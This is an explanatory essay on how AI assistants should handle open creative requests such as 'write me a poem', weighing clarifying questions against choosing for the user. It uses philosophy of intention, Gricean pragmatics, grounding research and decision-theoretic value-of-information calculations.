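# Open creative requests: when users want the AI to choose and not to ask

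## What it means to leave a creative choice to an AI

An open creative request is a request for a creative work, such as a poem, a story or a picture, that leaves important features of the work unspecified. People often make such requests of AI assistants. The assistant can choose the missing features itself or ask the user first, and users differ in which they want.

"Write me a poem" is about as open as a request gets, since it doesn't specify a subject, form, length, tone or reader. Suppose three people type this. Ruth is on a train and wants something to read. She wants the assistant to decide what the poem is about and how it's written, and part of the pleasure is finding out. Omar needs a sonnet for a friend who is retiring, but hasn't mentioned this to the assistant. Jill wants a poem but doesn't yet know what kind. She will find a solemn one too heavy and a limerick too silly, but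 she will recognize the right one when she sees it.

For Ruth, subject and form are delegated choices, which are features that a user deliberately leaves to the AI's judgment. Omar has unstated preferences, meaning wishes about these features that he has not expressed. Jill's preferences are unformed. She has no wish yet, but she will accept some options and reject others when she sees them. The terms apply to individual features of a work, so one request can mix them. For example, Omar may be set on a sonnet but glad to leave the imagery to the AI.

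If the assistant asks what the poem should be about, Omar can tell it. Ruth has to make a choice she was trying to leave to the assistant, and Jill has no answer.

### Settled intentions with open details

The underlying distinction comes from *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a taxonomy that draws on the philosophy of mind and action and applies it to 198 interactive AI systems. Part of the taxonomy classifies details that the user has not specified and the system must decide. Such a detail is "underconstrained" if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user's intent. It is "underexpressed" if the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, as Omar does. It is "indeterminate" if the user has no answer yet but cares about the choice, and would form an answer by reacting to alternatives, as Jill would. Ruth's case fits "underconstrained"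 loosely.

The underconstrained and indeterminate cases rest on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that a person can settle on an intention without settling all its details. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who firmly decides to pick up a book at a bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and which credit card to use. They call this the structural partiality of plans, and they think it sensible because deliberation takes time, nobody can foresee everything, and details worked out far in advance often go to waste.

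An unfinished plan still limits how its owner can finish it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman describes intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday before working out how to reach the airport. His plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine but leaves him free to take a cab or a bus after the meeting. Similarly, someone who asks only for a poem to read at a funeral leaves the form open but still rules out a great many poems.

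So Ruth and Jill have each decided to have a poem but left part of the decision unmade. They are neither confused nor holding anything back. Omar, by contrast, knows exactly what he wants but hasn't stated all of it. Bratman's traveller also starts with an incomplete plan, but he fills it in himself later. Ruth hands that work to someone else, which raises the question, one a solitary planner never faces, of what she may expect of whoever does it.

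Ram and colleagues coded what each system's design presupposes about its users, because they could not tell from a paper describing a system what its users were thinking. Applying the taxonomy to actual people therefore takes some care. A designer can decide to treat every missing detail as underconstrained and fill it with a default, but that decision does not change the fact that Omar wants a sonnet.

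### Why delegation differs from indifference

Ram and colleagues' underconstrained category is wider than delegated choice, because it includes both details that users left open on purpose and details they never thought about. Their example is Sonora, a system for building three-dimensional soundscapes by voice, where a command to add a sound may leave out its volume and position. Someone who asks for birdsong probably hasn't thought about the volume, so they haven't delegated it, and a sensible default will usually do. If the default annoys them, they had an unformed preference. Users delegate a feature only when they mean to leave it to the assistant, and they then generally expect the assistant to use some judgment.

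That is why "any reasonable choice" describes Ruth poorly. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* explains that people choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives and just take one. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of apparently identical ones. The guest has no reason to prefer any of them and loses nothing by taking the nearest. Ruth can have no preference between herons and bus stations as subjects and still much prefer a good poem to a dull one, so she isn't indifferent in the way that would let the assistant pick a subject and form at random. She may also hope for a poem she would never have thought to request. A diner who orders omakase, leaving the dishes to the chef, is in much the same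 position.

*Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) supports this. It argues, against a common view, that a person can truly say she wants something even though some ways of getting it would not satisfy her desire. In its example, Millie says that she wants to drink milk when the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, and Millie is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, even though it is milk. So her desire is more specific than what she said. What she said is still true. If someone objects that she really wants fresh milk, she has nothing to take back, because she wants milk and also wants fresh milk. Ruth likewise speaks truly when she says that she wants a poem, and a limp poem still fails to give her what she wanted.

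Ruth arguably has an unstated preference too, since she wants a good poem, but unlike Omar's, it isn't one the assistant can usefully ask about. If the assistant asks Omar about the form, he will say "a sonnet", and the assistant can act on that. Asking Ruth whether she wants the poem to be good wouldn't help the assistant decide what to write. Her standard applies to the whole poem, and meeting it is the task she gave the assistant.

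Small studies of creative tools have found people making roughly this distinction themselves. For *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI*, Yin, Chiang and Xiao (2026) built a camera that prints a picture of the surroundings altered to match a few spoken words, and 15 people walked around with it for about 50 minutes. Participants who had a particular image in mind were often disappointed when the print differed from it. Those with looser expectations tended to enjoy the AI's interpretation of their words. One of them had told the camera "I am hungry" with no result in mind. The same person could take either attitude. One participant described adjusting her input to get the result she wanted, but elsewhere said she'd had no picture in her head. These remarks come from interviews about a first encounter with an odd device, so they don't show how common each attitude is, but they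 do suggest that an assistant should not sort its users into fixed types.

Even people who ask an AI for surprises want limits on them. In *TombWriter* (2026), a study of a tool for writing stories with AI, participants wanted the AI to be unpredictable but to stay within the story's logic. One said surprises must be "consistent with the intention". This writer let the AI decide what characters did but didn't want it to change their personalities. The writer was happy for a mean character to deliver an unexpected insult, but frustrated when a sassy one suddenly broke down and cried.

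People can also stop delegating partway through a piece of work. In *PaintCopilot* (2026), users of a painting system often welcomed unexpected suggestions early, while the outcome was open, but found them disruptive once contours and details had become more precise. They took decisions back by undoing the system's strokes or painting over them. The study calls this selective delegation, in which a person chooses which creative decisions to hand over and reclaims them when they start to matter.

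### Preferences that do not exist yet

Jill is easy to mistake for Omar, because both will reject a poem that doesn't suit them. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training language models to help people like Jill, describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, which feels wrong, so the user suggests a "unique" tone. When asked what kind of unique tone, the user can only say something different. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down revision is too distant. After several more rounds, the user works out that they want an essay that is personally revealing and emotionally restrained.

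They model such a wish as a series of steps from the general to the particular. Someone wants a poem with an animal in it. A draft about a dog makes her realize that she wants the animal to be a pet, and she may later narrow that to a cat. At each step she can put into words only what she has already discovered, so she can't answer the open question "what type of pet?", but a draft with a cat in it might show her that the animal should be a cat.

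The model assumes that Jill's preference for the cat in some sense existed before she discovered it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real user may begin with no direction and form a wish from whatever the assistant shows her, which gives the assistant more influence over what she ends up wanting. Ram and colleagues make a similar point about systems that offer users a set of candidates, where different candidates would have produced a different intent. If Jill's first draft had been about the sea, she might have ended up with a different poem and been just as pleased with it. Better questions therefore can't always uncover a user's preference, because it may not have formed yet.

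*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) proposes telling an unformed wish from a badly expressed one by asking the person directly and seeing whether they can answer. In its invented example, a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account before Friday and receives a written risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what was needed, but cannot say what was. Over two more exchanges, the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. Better wording would not have helped at the start, because the manager did not yet have a definite request in mind.

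The test separates Jill from Omar well enough, but it is less useful with Ruth, who didn't want to be asked. Her "whatever you like" can also look much like Jill's "I'm not sure." The difference may become clear only when they have a poem to react to, because Jill is more likely than Ruth to send it back over its tone.

### Complete requests with endless answers

A request that leaves this much open can still be specified well enough. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) sorts queries by whether they are sufficiently specified and whether they have finitely or infinitely many valid answers. "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" is well specified and has a finite set of answers. "Which continent is the most diverse?" also has a finite set, but is underspecified until someone says what "diverse" means. "Why do people lie?" is underspecified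 and has infinitely many answers, because it could be a question about psychology, society or philosophy. "Write a poem about AI" also has infinitely many answers, but Kirsten and colleagues count it as correctly specified because it is specified sufficiently for the standard that decides whether an answer is valid. Any poem about AI meets that standard, and infinitely many such poems are possible.

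The typology classes "Recommend me a good book" as underspecified, because what makes a book good for this reader depends on age, interests and language, and the query mentions none of them. Whether "write me a poem" is also underspecified depends on the standard for judging the result. The request is complete if any decent poem will do, but it is as deficient as the one about the book if the poem must suit Omar's friend at the retirement party. The typology sorts queries by their wording together with a standard for judging answers, and in a creative request the user often has a standard in mind but doesn't state it.

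*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes a different distinction, between ambiguous and underspecified requests. An ambiguous request has more than one interpretation. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits something needed to solve it, as when a medical question leaves out a fact about the patient. Ruth's request is neither, because it has one natural reading and the assistant already has all it needs to write the poem. Methods for detecting missing information can therefore wrongly treat the freedom she gave on purpose as a fault to fix.

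### Asking, assuming and offering

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks before doing the work, to learn what the user wants. The assistant may instead make a stated assumption, which is a choice it names so that the user can correct it, as in "I've assumed this is for reading aloud, so I kept it short." A closing offer, such as "Would you like another version?", comes after the work is done. It may be worded just like a clarifying question, but the user already has a poem and can easily ignore the offer.

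*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) similarly sorts how deep research agents (AI systems that look up sources and write reports) respond to queries with key information missing. An agent may ask for the information, proceed on an explicit assumption, or proceed with no sign of having noticed the gap. Every agent tested did the last most often. In three out of four conditions, answer quality fell more when agents stated assumptions than when they showed no sign of noticing the gap. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions because, as the study suggests, the gaps that agents noticed may have been more serious.

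An assistant's silence is harder to interpret when the request is for a poem. If it writes about herons for Ruth without comment, it may have missed that her request was open, or it may have done exactly what she hoped, and the poem alone doesn't show which. Follow-up questions can also have different purposes. Ram and colleagues note that a question may help a user state an existing preference or discover one that is still forming, and that these are different problems even though the interaction looks the same.

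### Evidence about which user is typing

A four-word request doesn't contain enough information to tell Ruth, Omar and Jill apart, so researchers need other evidence. Theorists can work out what an assistant should do given how likely it is to be dealing with each of them and how much a question burdens the user, but those likelihoods have to come from observation. Research on shared creative control shows which decisions people keep, hand over and take back when a tool lets them, and the tools show what their designers assumed about users. Experiments with people can provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can ask participants what they have in mind before the assistant replies. Their weakness is that the task is assigned, so a participant may have no retiring friend to write for.

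Simulated users are language models that play the person making the request. Researchers know what these users want because they wrote the wishes themselves. But they also decide the mix of users, and if they give every one a hidden wish, the study includes no one like Ruth. Measurements of models can establish whether a model mistakes an open request for an unclear one and how varied its choices are when it goes ahead, but they provide only indirect information about users. Companies' written rules show which kind of user a company wants its models to expect. Complaints come from real people with purposes of their own. They can establish that users like Ruth exist and are annoyed, but not how many there are for each user like Omar, who answered the question, got his sonnet and had no reason to complain.

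## The theory of when to ask and when to choose

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. An assistant that can't tell Ruth, Omar and Jill apart can use it to compare the results it expects from asking with those it expects from going ahead.

### Acting on a guess about the user's goal

Interface designers faced this problem long before chatbots. In the 1990s, some wanted software that would work out what a person was trying to do and do it for them, while others thought designers should focus on tools that people control directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed combining the two approaches and set out twelve principles for interfaces in which people and software work on a task together.

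Several of the principles also apply to poems. Software should account for its uncertainty about the user's goal and weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks before it acts. It should ask about the most important uncertainties, while "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". It should also make wrong guesses easy to reject and let the user refine an imperfect result. Finally, it should keep recent exchanges in memory and continue to learn what the user wants.

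Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to correct. If it asked and got no answer, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

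The choice among these three responses depends on expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If *g* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is *g* times the value of acting when the user wants it, plus (1 − *g*) times the value of acting when they don't. The formulas for doing nothing and asking have the same form. Asking is typically worse than doing what the user wants, because it delays them, but better than doing something they don't want. So as *g* rises, the best response usually changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

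Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 to a user who wants an appointment and 0 to one who doesn't, doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.8 to the same two users, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. LookOut should then do nothing when *g* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window does more harm to someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while a failure to help does more harm to someone in a rush, which lowers it. LookOut also let people set the thresholds themselves.

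Someone who types "write me a poem" has asked for the service, so doing nothing is not an option. The assistant is uncertain which poem would suit them and whether they want to decide that themselves.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the result is expected to be if the assistant asks before acting, before subtracting the cost of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when AI agents should ask for clarification, traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, who also train a model to ask better questions and try it out on people, write it like this:

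$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is a question the assistant might ask, and *o* is the answer the user might give. The variable *y* is a possible result, such as a particular poem, and *U<sub>u</sub>(y)* is how good that result would be for the user *u*. The symbol 𝔼 means an average weighted by probability, and max means the assistant takes the best *y* available.

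The part after the minus sign is the value of going ahead now. The assistant estimates how good each poem it could write would be for this user, given what they have said, and takes the highest estimate. For the part before the minus sign, it imagines each answer the user might give, estimates how good the best poem it could write after hearing that answer would be, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is.

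Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Omar wants a sonnet and a 40% chance that he wants free verse. A poem in the right form is worth 1 to him and a poem in the wrong form is worth 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best guess is a sonnet, with an expected value of 0.6. If it asks, it will get the form right, for a value of 1, so the question is worth 0.4. Ruth would be equally happy with a good sonnet or good free verse, so asking her is worth 0.

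The value of asking Ruth is zero because no answer from her would help the assistant write a better poem, even if it has no idea whether it will write about herons or bus stations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticize methods that make an assistant ask whenever its confidence falls below a set level, because such methods don't account for what depends on the answer. These methods are poorly suited to creative requests. There usually isn't one right subject for a poem, so an assistant will nearly always have low confidence that it has found it.

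*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns the same idea into a test for AI agents that help people make decisions. The agent has a brief and some records, and a person knows other facts that appear in neither. For each hidden fact, a program calculates the regret, which is how much worse the agent's plan could be if that fact stayed hidden. Some hidden facts wouldn't change the plan, and a good agent doesn't ask about those. If Omar's friend ran a bakery for forty years, a poem that leaves this out will be worse, but the friend's shoe size almost certainly makes no difference.

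Which facts matter depends on what the work is for. M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the wood sounds absurd unless the user has said that the picture will advertise a furniture catalog.

Their formula doesn't account for the burden of asking. An assistant with sound estimates can always ignore an answer, so by this formula a question never has negative value, and the assistant has no reason to stop asking while the user keeps answering. Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each question. Their assistant estimates the value of several possible questions and asks the best one if its value exceeds the penalty. Otherwise it goes ahead without asking. They argue that the decision should depend on how ambiguous the request is, how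 much harm a wrong action would do, and how much effort a question demands of the user. In tests that included guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Each of those tasks had a target for the assistant to find, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for someone like Ruth.

The formula also leaves out how Ruth gets the poem, which matters to her. It counts only the value of the finished poem. If the assistant asks her to choose a subject and she says herons, she may get the same poem she would have got anyway, but she has had to choose, and the herons no longer surprise her.

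### A rule for open creative requests

A simple rule can include that loss. It needs five quantities, with the costs all on one scale:

- *d* is the chance that the user has delegated the choice.
- *p* is the chance that the assistant's guess will miss the user's wish, if they have one.
- *r* is the cost of redoing the work after a miss.
- *c* is the cost of a question, including the effort of reading it, thinking about it and typing a reply.
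- *s* is the surprise or relief that someone who delegated loses when the assistant asks.

If the assistant goes ahead, it runs into trouble only when the user has a wish, which has probability 1 − *d*, and the guess misses it, which has probability *p*. The cost is then *r*, so the expected cost of going ahead is (1 − *d*)·*p*·*r*. If the assistant asks, every user pays *c*, and those who delegated also lose *s*, so the expected cost of asking is *c* + *d*·*s*. The assistant should therefore ask only if

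(1 − *d*)·*p*·*r* > *c* + *d*·*s*

The left side is the value of information for this simplified case. Ruth could dislike her poem whether or not the assistant asks her a question first. That risk is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

A bare request for a poem might have *c* = 0.5, *s* = 1, a 75% chance that the user has delegated the form (*d* = 0.75), a 50% chance that a guess would miss if they haven't (*p* = 0.5), and a burden of 2 for redoing the poem. All numbers in these examples are invented. The left side is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, and the right side is 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. The burden of asking is five times the burden it saves, so the assistant should choose.

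Suppose someone wants a card for their spouse, much like the Valentine's card example in OpenAI's rules for its models. People usually have some idea of what they want to say to a spouse, so let *d* be 0.2. The assistant knows nothing about the couple and will probably get it wrong, so let *p* be 0.9. With *r* still at 2, the left side is 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, so the assistant should ask.

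But redoing a card may not take much effort. If the user can glance at four lines and reply "less soppy, and mention the canal boat", *r* might be only 0.5. The left side then falls to 0.36 while the right side stays at 0.7, so the assistant does better to write a draft, even though it is still very likely to guess wrong.

Rearranging the rule shows that asking is worthwhile only when *d* is below (*pr* − *c*) / (*pr* + *s*). This threshold is 0.25 for the poem, so the assistant should ask only if it thinks fewer than a quarter of such users have delegated. For the card that is hard to correct, it is about 0.46. For the card that is easy to correct, the threshold is negative because *pr* is smaller than *c*, so the assistant shouldn't ask even if it is certain that the user has a definite wish.

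The chance of a miss depends on how specific the task is. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) defines a task's specificity as the least information about the user's intended result that the finished work must contain to be acceptable. Its example of low specificity is "generate a poem", since many different poems would do. If all possible works are equally likely, one bit of specificity means that half would be acceptable, so a random guess misses half the time. At about 3.3 bits, only one in ten would be acceptable, so a random guess misses nine times in ten. These are the values of *p* in the poem and card examples. An assistant that has read a lot of poems and cards should do better than a random guess, which is another reason to go ahead without asking.

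The harm from a miss also varies. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents handle users' preferences, separates unstated preferences that the user treats as hard requirements from those on which the user has some flexibility. An agent that misses a hard requirement gets no credit for it. If Omar would have liked a sonnet but doesn't need one, he may well take the free verse to the party, and *r* is small, but if the organizers are printing everyone's sonnets in a booklet, he can't use it. The harm can also exceed the trouble of a rewrite, as when a user notices the mistake only after the card has reached their spouse.

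The rule assumes that the user's answer resolves the choice, which is roughly true for Omar but false for Jill. To allow for this, one can multiply the left side by the chance that the answer does resolve it. In the expensive card example, the left side is 1.44 if every user can answer. If only 40% can, it drops to about 0.58, which is below the 0.7 burden of asking, so the assistant should write a draft even though corrections are expensive.

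Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as the price, neckline or material, participants could state a preference, request examples or request a technical explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions outright. When people requested examples, they went on to state a preference 85% of the time, and when they requested explanations, they did so 75% of the time. The study doesn't show how many would have given an answer if pressed, or whether they would have been happy with the sweater. It does suggest that the right help depends on the feature. For example, someone who has never heard of a villanelle can't say whether they want one until the assistant explains what it is.

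The same arithmetic limits how many questions are worth asking. Suppose one answer about the card lowers the chance of a miss from 0.9 to 0.3. Even if *d* stays at 0.2, a second question could save at most 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 it takes to ask. An exception is when the first answer makes a better question possible, as it sometimes does. Learning that the card is for an anniversary helps little by itself, but it lets the assistant ask how the couple met.

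### How likely is it that the user has delegated?

One way to estimate *d*, the least familiar quantity in the rule, starts from what the user didn't say. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argues that people in conversation generally cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Grice mostly discusses people exchanging information, but says the scheme should extend to influencing and directing what others do, which would include requesting a poem.

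If speakers follow these maxims, listeners can learn from what they leave out. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France, one of whom hopes to visit a friend. He asks his companion where the friend lives, and the companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Since the companion knows he needs a more specific answer, he can conclude that the companion doesn't know which town it is. Similarly, someone who strongly wanted a sonnet would normally have said so, since the assistant can't know that without being told. If they didn't mention a form, they probably don't have one in mind.

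Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, lets us calculate this. Suppose 100 people want a poem and 50 of them are delegating the form. Of those 50, 90% say nothing about form, and the rest say something like "any form you like". Of the other 50, 30% say nothing about form. That makes 45 silent people who are delegating and 15 who are not, so the chance that a silent user has delegated is 45 out of 60, or 0.75, which is the value of *d* in the poem example.

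Leaving out details is weaker evidence of delegation when nearly everyone does it. Many people would first ask only for a card and plan to add the details later. If people who delegate and people who don't are equally likely to omit details at first, the assistant learns nothing from the omission, and *d* doesn't change. For a spouse's card, *d* might start at 0.2 and stay there.

Users can also say that they want the assistant to choose. If 20% of people who delegate say "surprise me" and only 1% of the others do, hearing it raises *d* from 0.5 to about 0.95. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether its uncertainty is about a fact it could look up or a choice that belongs to the user. Its instructions classify "surprise me" and "I don't care" as unresolved user choices, along with cases where the user hasn't yet picked one of two colors. This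 is correct in that no fact is missing, but someone who says "surprise me" has already declined to choose, and an assistant that responds by offering them a choice ignores that decision. The same instructions list "whatever is cheaper", which delegates the choice but tells the agent how to make it. Asking for a poem with "something short to cheer me up" does much the same.

These phrases apply only to things the assistant can decide. A user who wants a surprising card for their wife can leave the tone and imagery to the assistant, but not her name, which the assistant can't know. If the card needs a name, the assistant should ask or leave a gap. A user who mentions a particular person or event has a specific use for the work, so they are more likely to have views about it that an uninformed guess would miss.

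The stakes matter in a similar way. Getting a poem wrong matters more for a funeral than for a train journey, so *r* is higher. People also tend to think harder about what they want when a lot depends on it, so *d* is probably lower. A deadline can be a reason to ask or a reason not to. Someone who needs a speech in ten minutes has no time for a bad draft, but may not have time for questions either.

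Earlier turns can be the best evidence, and Horvitz's principles about memory and continued learning are meant to make use of it. If the user has rejected two poems because of their form, they have a preference about form. If they answered the last question with "you decide", the assistant shouldn't ask another like it. History can also reduce *p* without changing *d*. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the agent uses the flights a person chose in five earlier rounds to predict the next choice. Similarly, if Omar has asked for sonnets five times, he still has a preference, but the assistant can satisfy it without asking.

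### Other reasons for leaving things out

Users often don't state their wishes, although the argument from Grice assumes they normally would. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues say that people are often "unable or rationally unwilling" to put their goals fully into words. Typing out every wish takes effort, and a good listener can work out many of them anyway. They used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it labelled more than 23% as missing something important to a good answer. This shows that omissions are common, but not how many of those people had an answer ready.

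Wagner and colleagues distinguish much the same cases as Omar's, Jill's and Ruth's, and add a fourth, true indifference. People in all four cases can use the same words. Someone with a clear intention may leave it unsaid because they trust the listener to infer it from shared knowledge. Wagner and colleagues regard such omissions as one of the strengths of natural language, because they let people say only what matters and leave the rest to context.

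Grice's own example also shows that silence doesn't always leave the choice to the listener. The person who says "somewhere in the South of France" is vague because they don't know exactly where the friend lives. Jill is silent about tone for a similar reason. So the maxims of quantity help to distinguish Omar from the other two, but do little to distinguish Ruth from Jill.

This lowers *d*, though less than one might expect. Suppose half of the people who haven't delegated are like Jill, and 90% of them are silent because they have nothing to say yet. The other half are like Omar, and 30% of them are silent. On average, 60% of those who haven't delegated are silent, and *d* falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If 90% of people like Omar are also silent, because typing is a chore, silence is no evidence of delegation and *d* falls to 0.5. With the poem's other numbers, asking is still not worthwhile in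 either case, because *d* would have to be below 0.25.

So the ambiguity of silence alone doesn't justify asking about a poem. Someone who favors asking also has to argue that few people delegate, or that misses are worse than the example assumes. If *r* is 4 instead of 2, asking is the better choice whenever *d* is below 0.5. Both are empirical questions, and the answers probably differ for a poem, a logo and a wedding speech.

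### How a draft can serve as a question

The rule treats asking and going ahead as alternatives, but a user's response to a finished poem can also provide information, as Jill's does. Research on human conversation offers an explanation for why this can be the easier way to reach an understanding.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, study how people make sure they have understood each other, a process they call grounding. Understanding is never perfect, so people aim for what is "sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She will make sure she has understood the details if she needs to get to his house, but a vague idea will do if they are just making conversation at a party. Omar's and Ruth's requests differ in much the same way in what an assistant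 has to understand about their poems.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that people in conversation try to minimize the work that both parties do together, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It is often easier to say something rough and let the other person help than to compose a complete and exact message. In one recorded example, a speaker begins to say what a tree has and gets stuck. The listener suggests "tentworms" instead of asking what the speaker means. The speaker accepts the guess with one word, and they move on.

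A draft works the same way. The user provides an incomplete description, the assistant fills it in, and the user accepts or corrects the result. The draft also shows how the assistant understood the request. Clark and Brennan observe that a relevant reply is normally good evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood tends to give an answer that doesn't fit. If Omar gets a melancholy poem about old age, he learns at once that the assistant has the wrong idea about the party, which he might not have learned from a question about rhyme.

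A stated assumption resembles the rising tone that speakers in these conversations sometimes use when they doubt that a description will be understood. The tone invites the listener to confirm or correct the description. An assistant that writes "I've assumed this is for reading aloud" gives the user the same chance, but the user doesn't need to reply if the assumption is right.

Whether this saves effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eleven "costs" of communicating, including composing a message, producing it, understanding it, waiting, changing speakers and repairing mistakes. Changing speakers is easy face to face but takes more effort in writing, so people who write to each other try to get more done in each turn. A question in a chat window uses a whole turn and may bring the user no closer to a poem. A draft takes longer to read than a question, but it might be all the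 user needs.

A human poet who guesses wrong about a commission may waste an afternoon, so the poet has good reason to ask questions before starting. An AI assistant can write a short poem in seconds, so the user's effort matters most, and many people find it easier to react to twelve lines than to describe in advance the poem they want.

People seem to prefer acting first when mistakes are easy to fix. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game in which an architect sees a target structure and describes it to a builder, who has to build it. When the architect's wording was ambiguous, builders hardly ever asked what it meant. They placed the blocks according to their best guess and then asked something like "like that?" They did this even though *d* was effectively zero, since the architect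 had a definite target in every game. Acting first is also the right choice under the rule when moving a few blocks is less trouble than asking a question.

The builders did ask about the task as a whole, such as whether a pattern would repeat or whether to build on both sides or just one. This is sensible, since a mistake about the overall plan can ruin a lot of work. In one game, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead on the wrong interpretation and then had to make extensive changes. Similarly, a writer about to produce a forty-page story for someone might check who the main character is, but not what color her coat is.

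An assistant can also offer several drafts. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a paper on advising people who want to change the outcome of an automated decision, scores a set of options by the expected value of the user's favorite. It notes that this measure is closely related to the value of information. Omar's earlier example shows why. A sonnet alone had an expected value of 0.6, because there was a 40% chance that he wanted free verse. If the assistant writes one of each, he can take the one he wants, for a value of 1. That is as good as asking him, and it would also work for someone who couldn't have named the form.

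The extra drafts take time to read. Herlihy and colleagues compare replies to an unclear request by how useful they are and how much effort they demand, using length as a rough measure of effort. A long answer that tries to cover every possibility can be a burden even if it includes the right one. Three haiku are easy to compare, but three short stories are a lot of reading for someone who wanted one.

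For longer work, Horvitz advises doing less when uncertain, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing at an appointment. An assistant could likewise write an opening paragraph before a story, or make a rough sketch before a finished picture. A wrong guess would then waste less work, but someone like Ruth would have to wait for what she asked for.

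A draft works as a question only if the user is willing to respond honestly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that listeners are under pressure to accept what they hear, because objecting takes effort and might offend the speaker or make the listener look foolish, so they often let things pass that they haven't understood. Few people need to worry about offending an assistant, but objecting still takes effort, and someone who thinks they have no taste in poetry may blame themselves for not liking the poem. If Jill reads a solemn draft and closes the window, the assistant can't tell whether she was satisfied or gave up.

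## What research on shared creative control has built and found

Long before chatbots could write poems, researchers were building programs that share creative work with a person, and they had to settle which decisions each would make. They use the term "mixed-initiative co-creativity" for creative work in which both the person and the software contribute without waiting to be told. Most of these programs help someone who is already working on a map, a drawing or a story, so they suit Omar and Jill better than Ruth, who wants to do none of the work herself. But the researchers also distinguish several kinds of control that the phrase "let the AI decide" lumps together, and some studies have tested them on people.

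### What counts as taking the initiative

The idea of initiative came into this field from research on dialogue. In 1997, Novick and Sutton reviewed the unsettled definitions of the word and proposed breaking it into simpler parts. In *Boosting Computational Creativity with Human Interaction in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creation Tasks*, Liapis and Yannakakis explain these parts as three decisions: what the conversation is about, when each party speaks, and when the problem is solved. A user makes all three when she asks for a poem, reads it and closes the window. If the assistant adds "Would you like another version?", it reopens the last decision by implying that the poem isn't finished, even though she may be happy with it.

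*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* makes a similar distinction between task initiative, held by whoever is leading the planning, and dialogue initiative, held by whoever is deciding what the conversation is about at that moment. If someone proposes a plan that won't work, a listener who only points out the problem takes the dialogue initiative. A listener who also proposes another plan takes the task initiative as well.

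Like the listener's objection, a clarifying question such as "Should it rhyme?" sets the topic and obliges the user to speak next, but it doesn't advance the poem. If the assistant silently decides on rhyming couplets, the user still runs the conversation, but the assistant has made a choice about the poem. Ram and colleagues draw the same distinction about the user's intent, which a system shapes without taking the initiative when it silently fills in a default. When it asks a clarifying question, it takes the initiative but doesn't shape the intent. An assistant can therefore seem deferential while running the conversation if it asks about everything, or seem obedient while making most of the decisions about the poem if it asks nothing.

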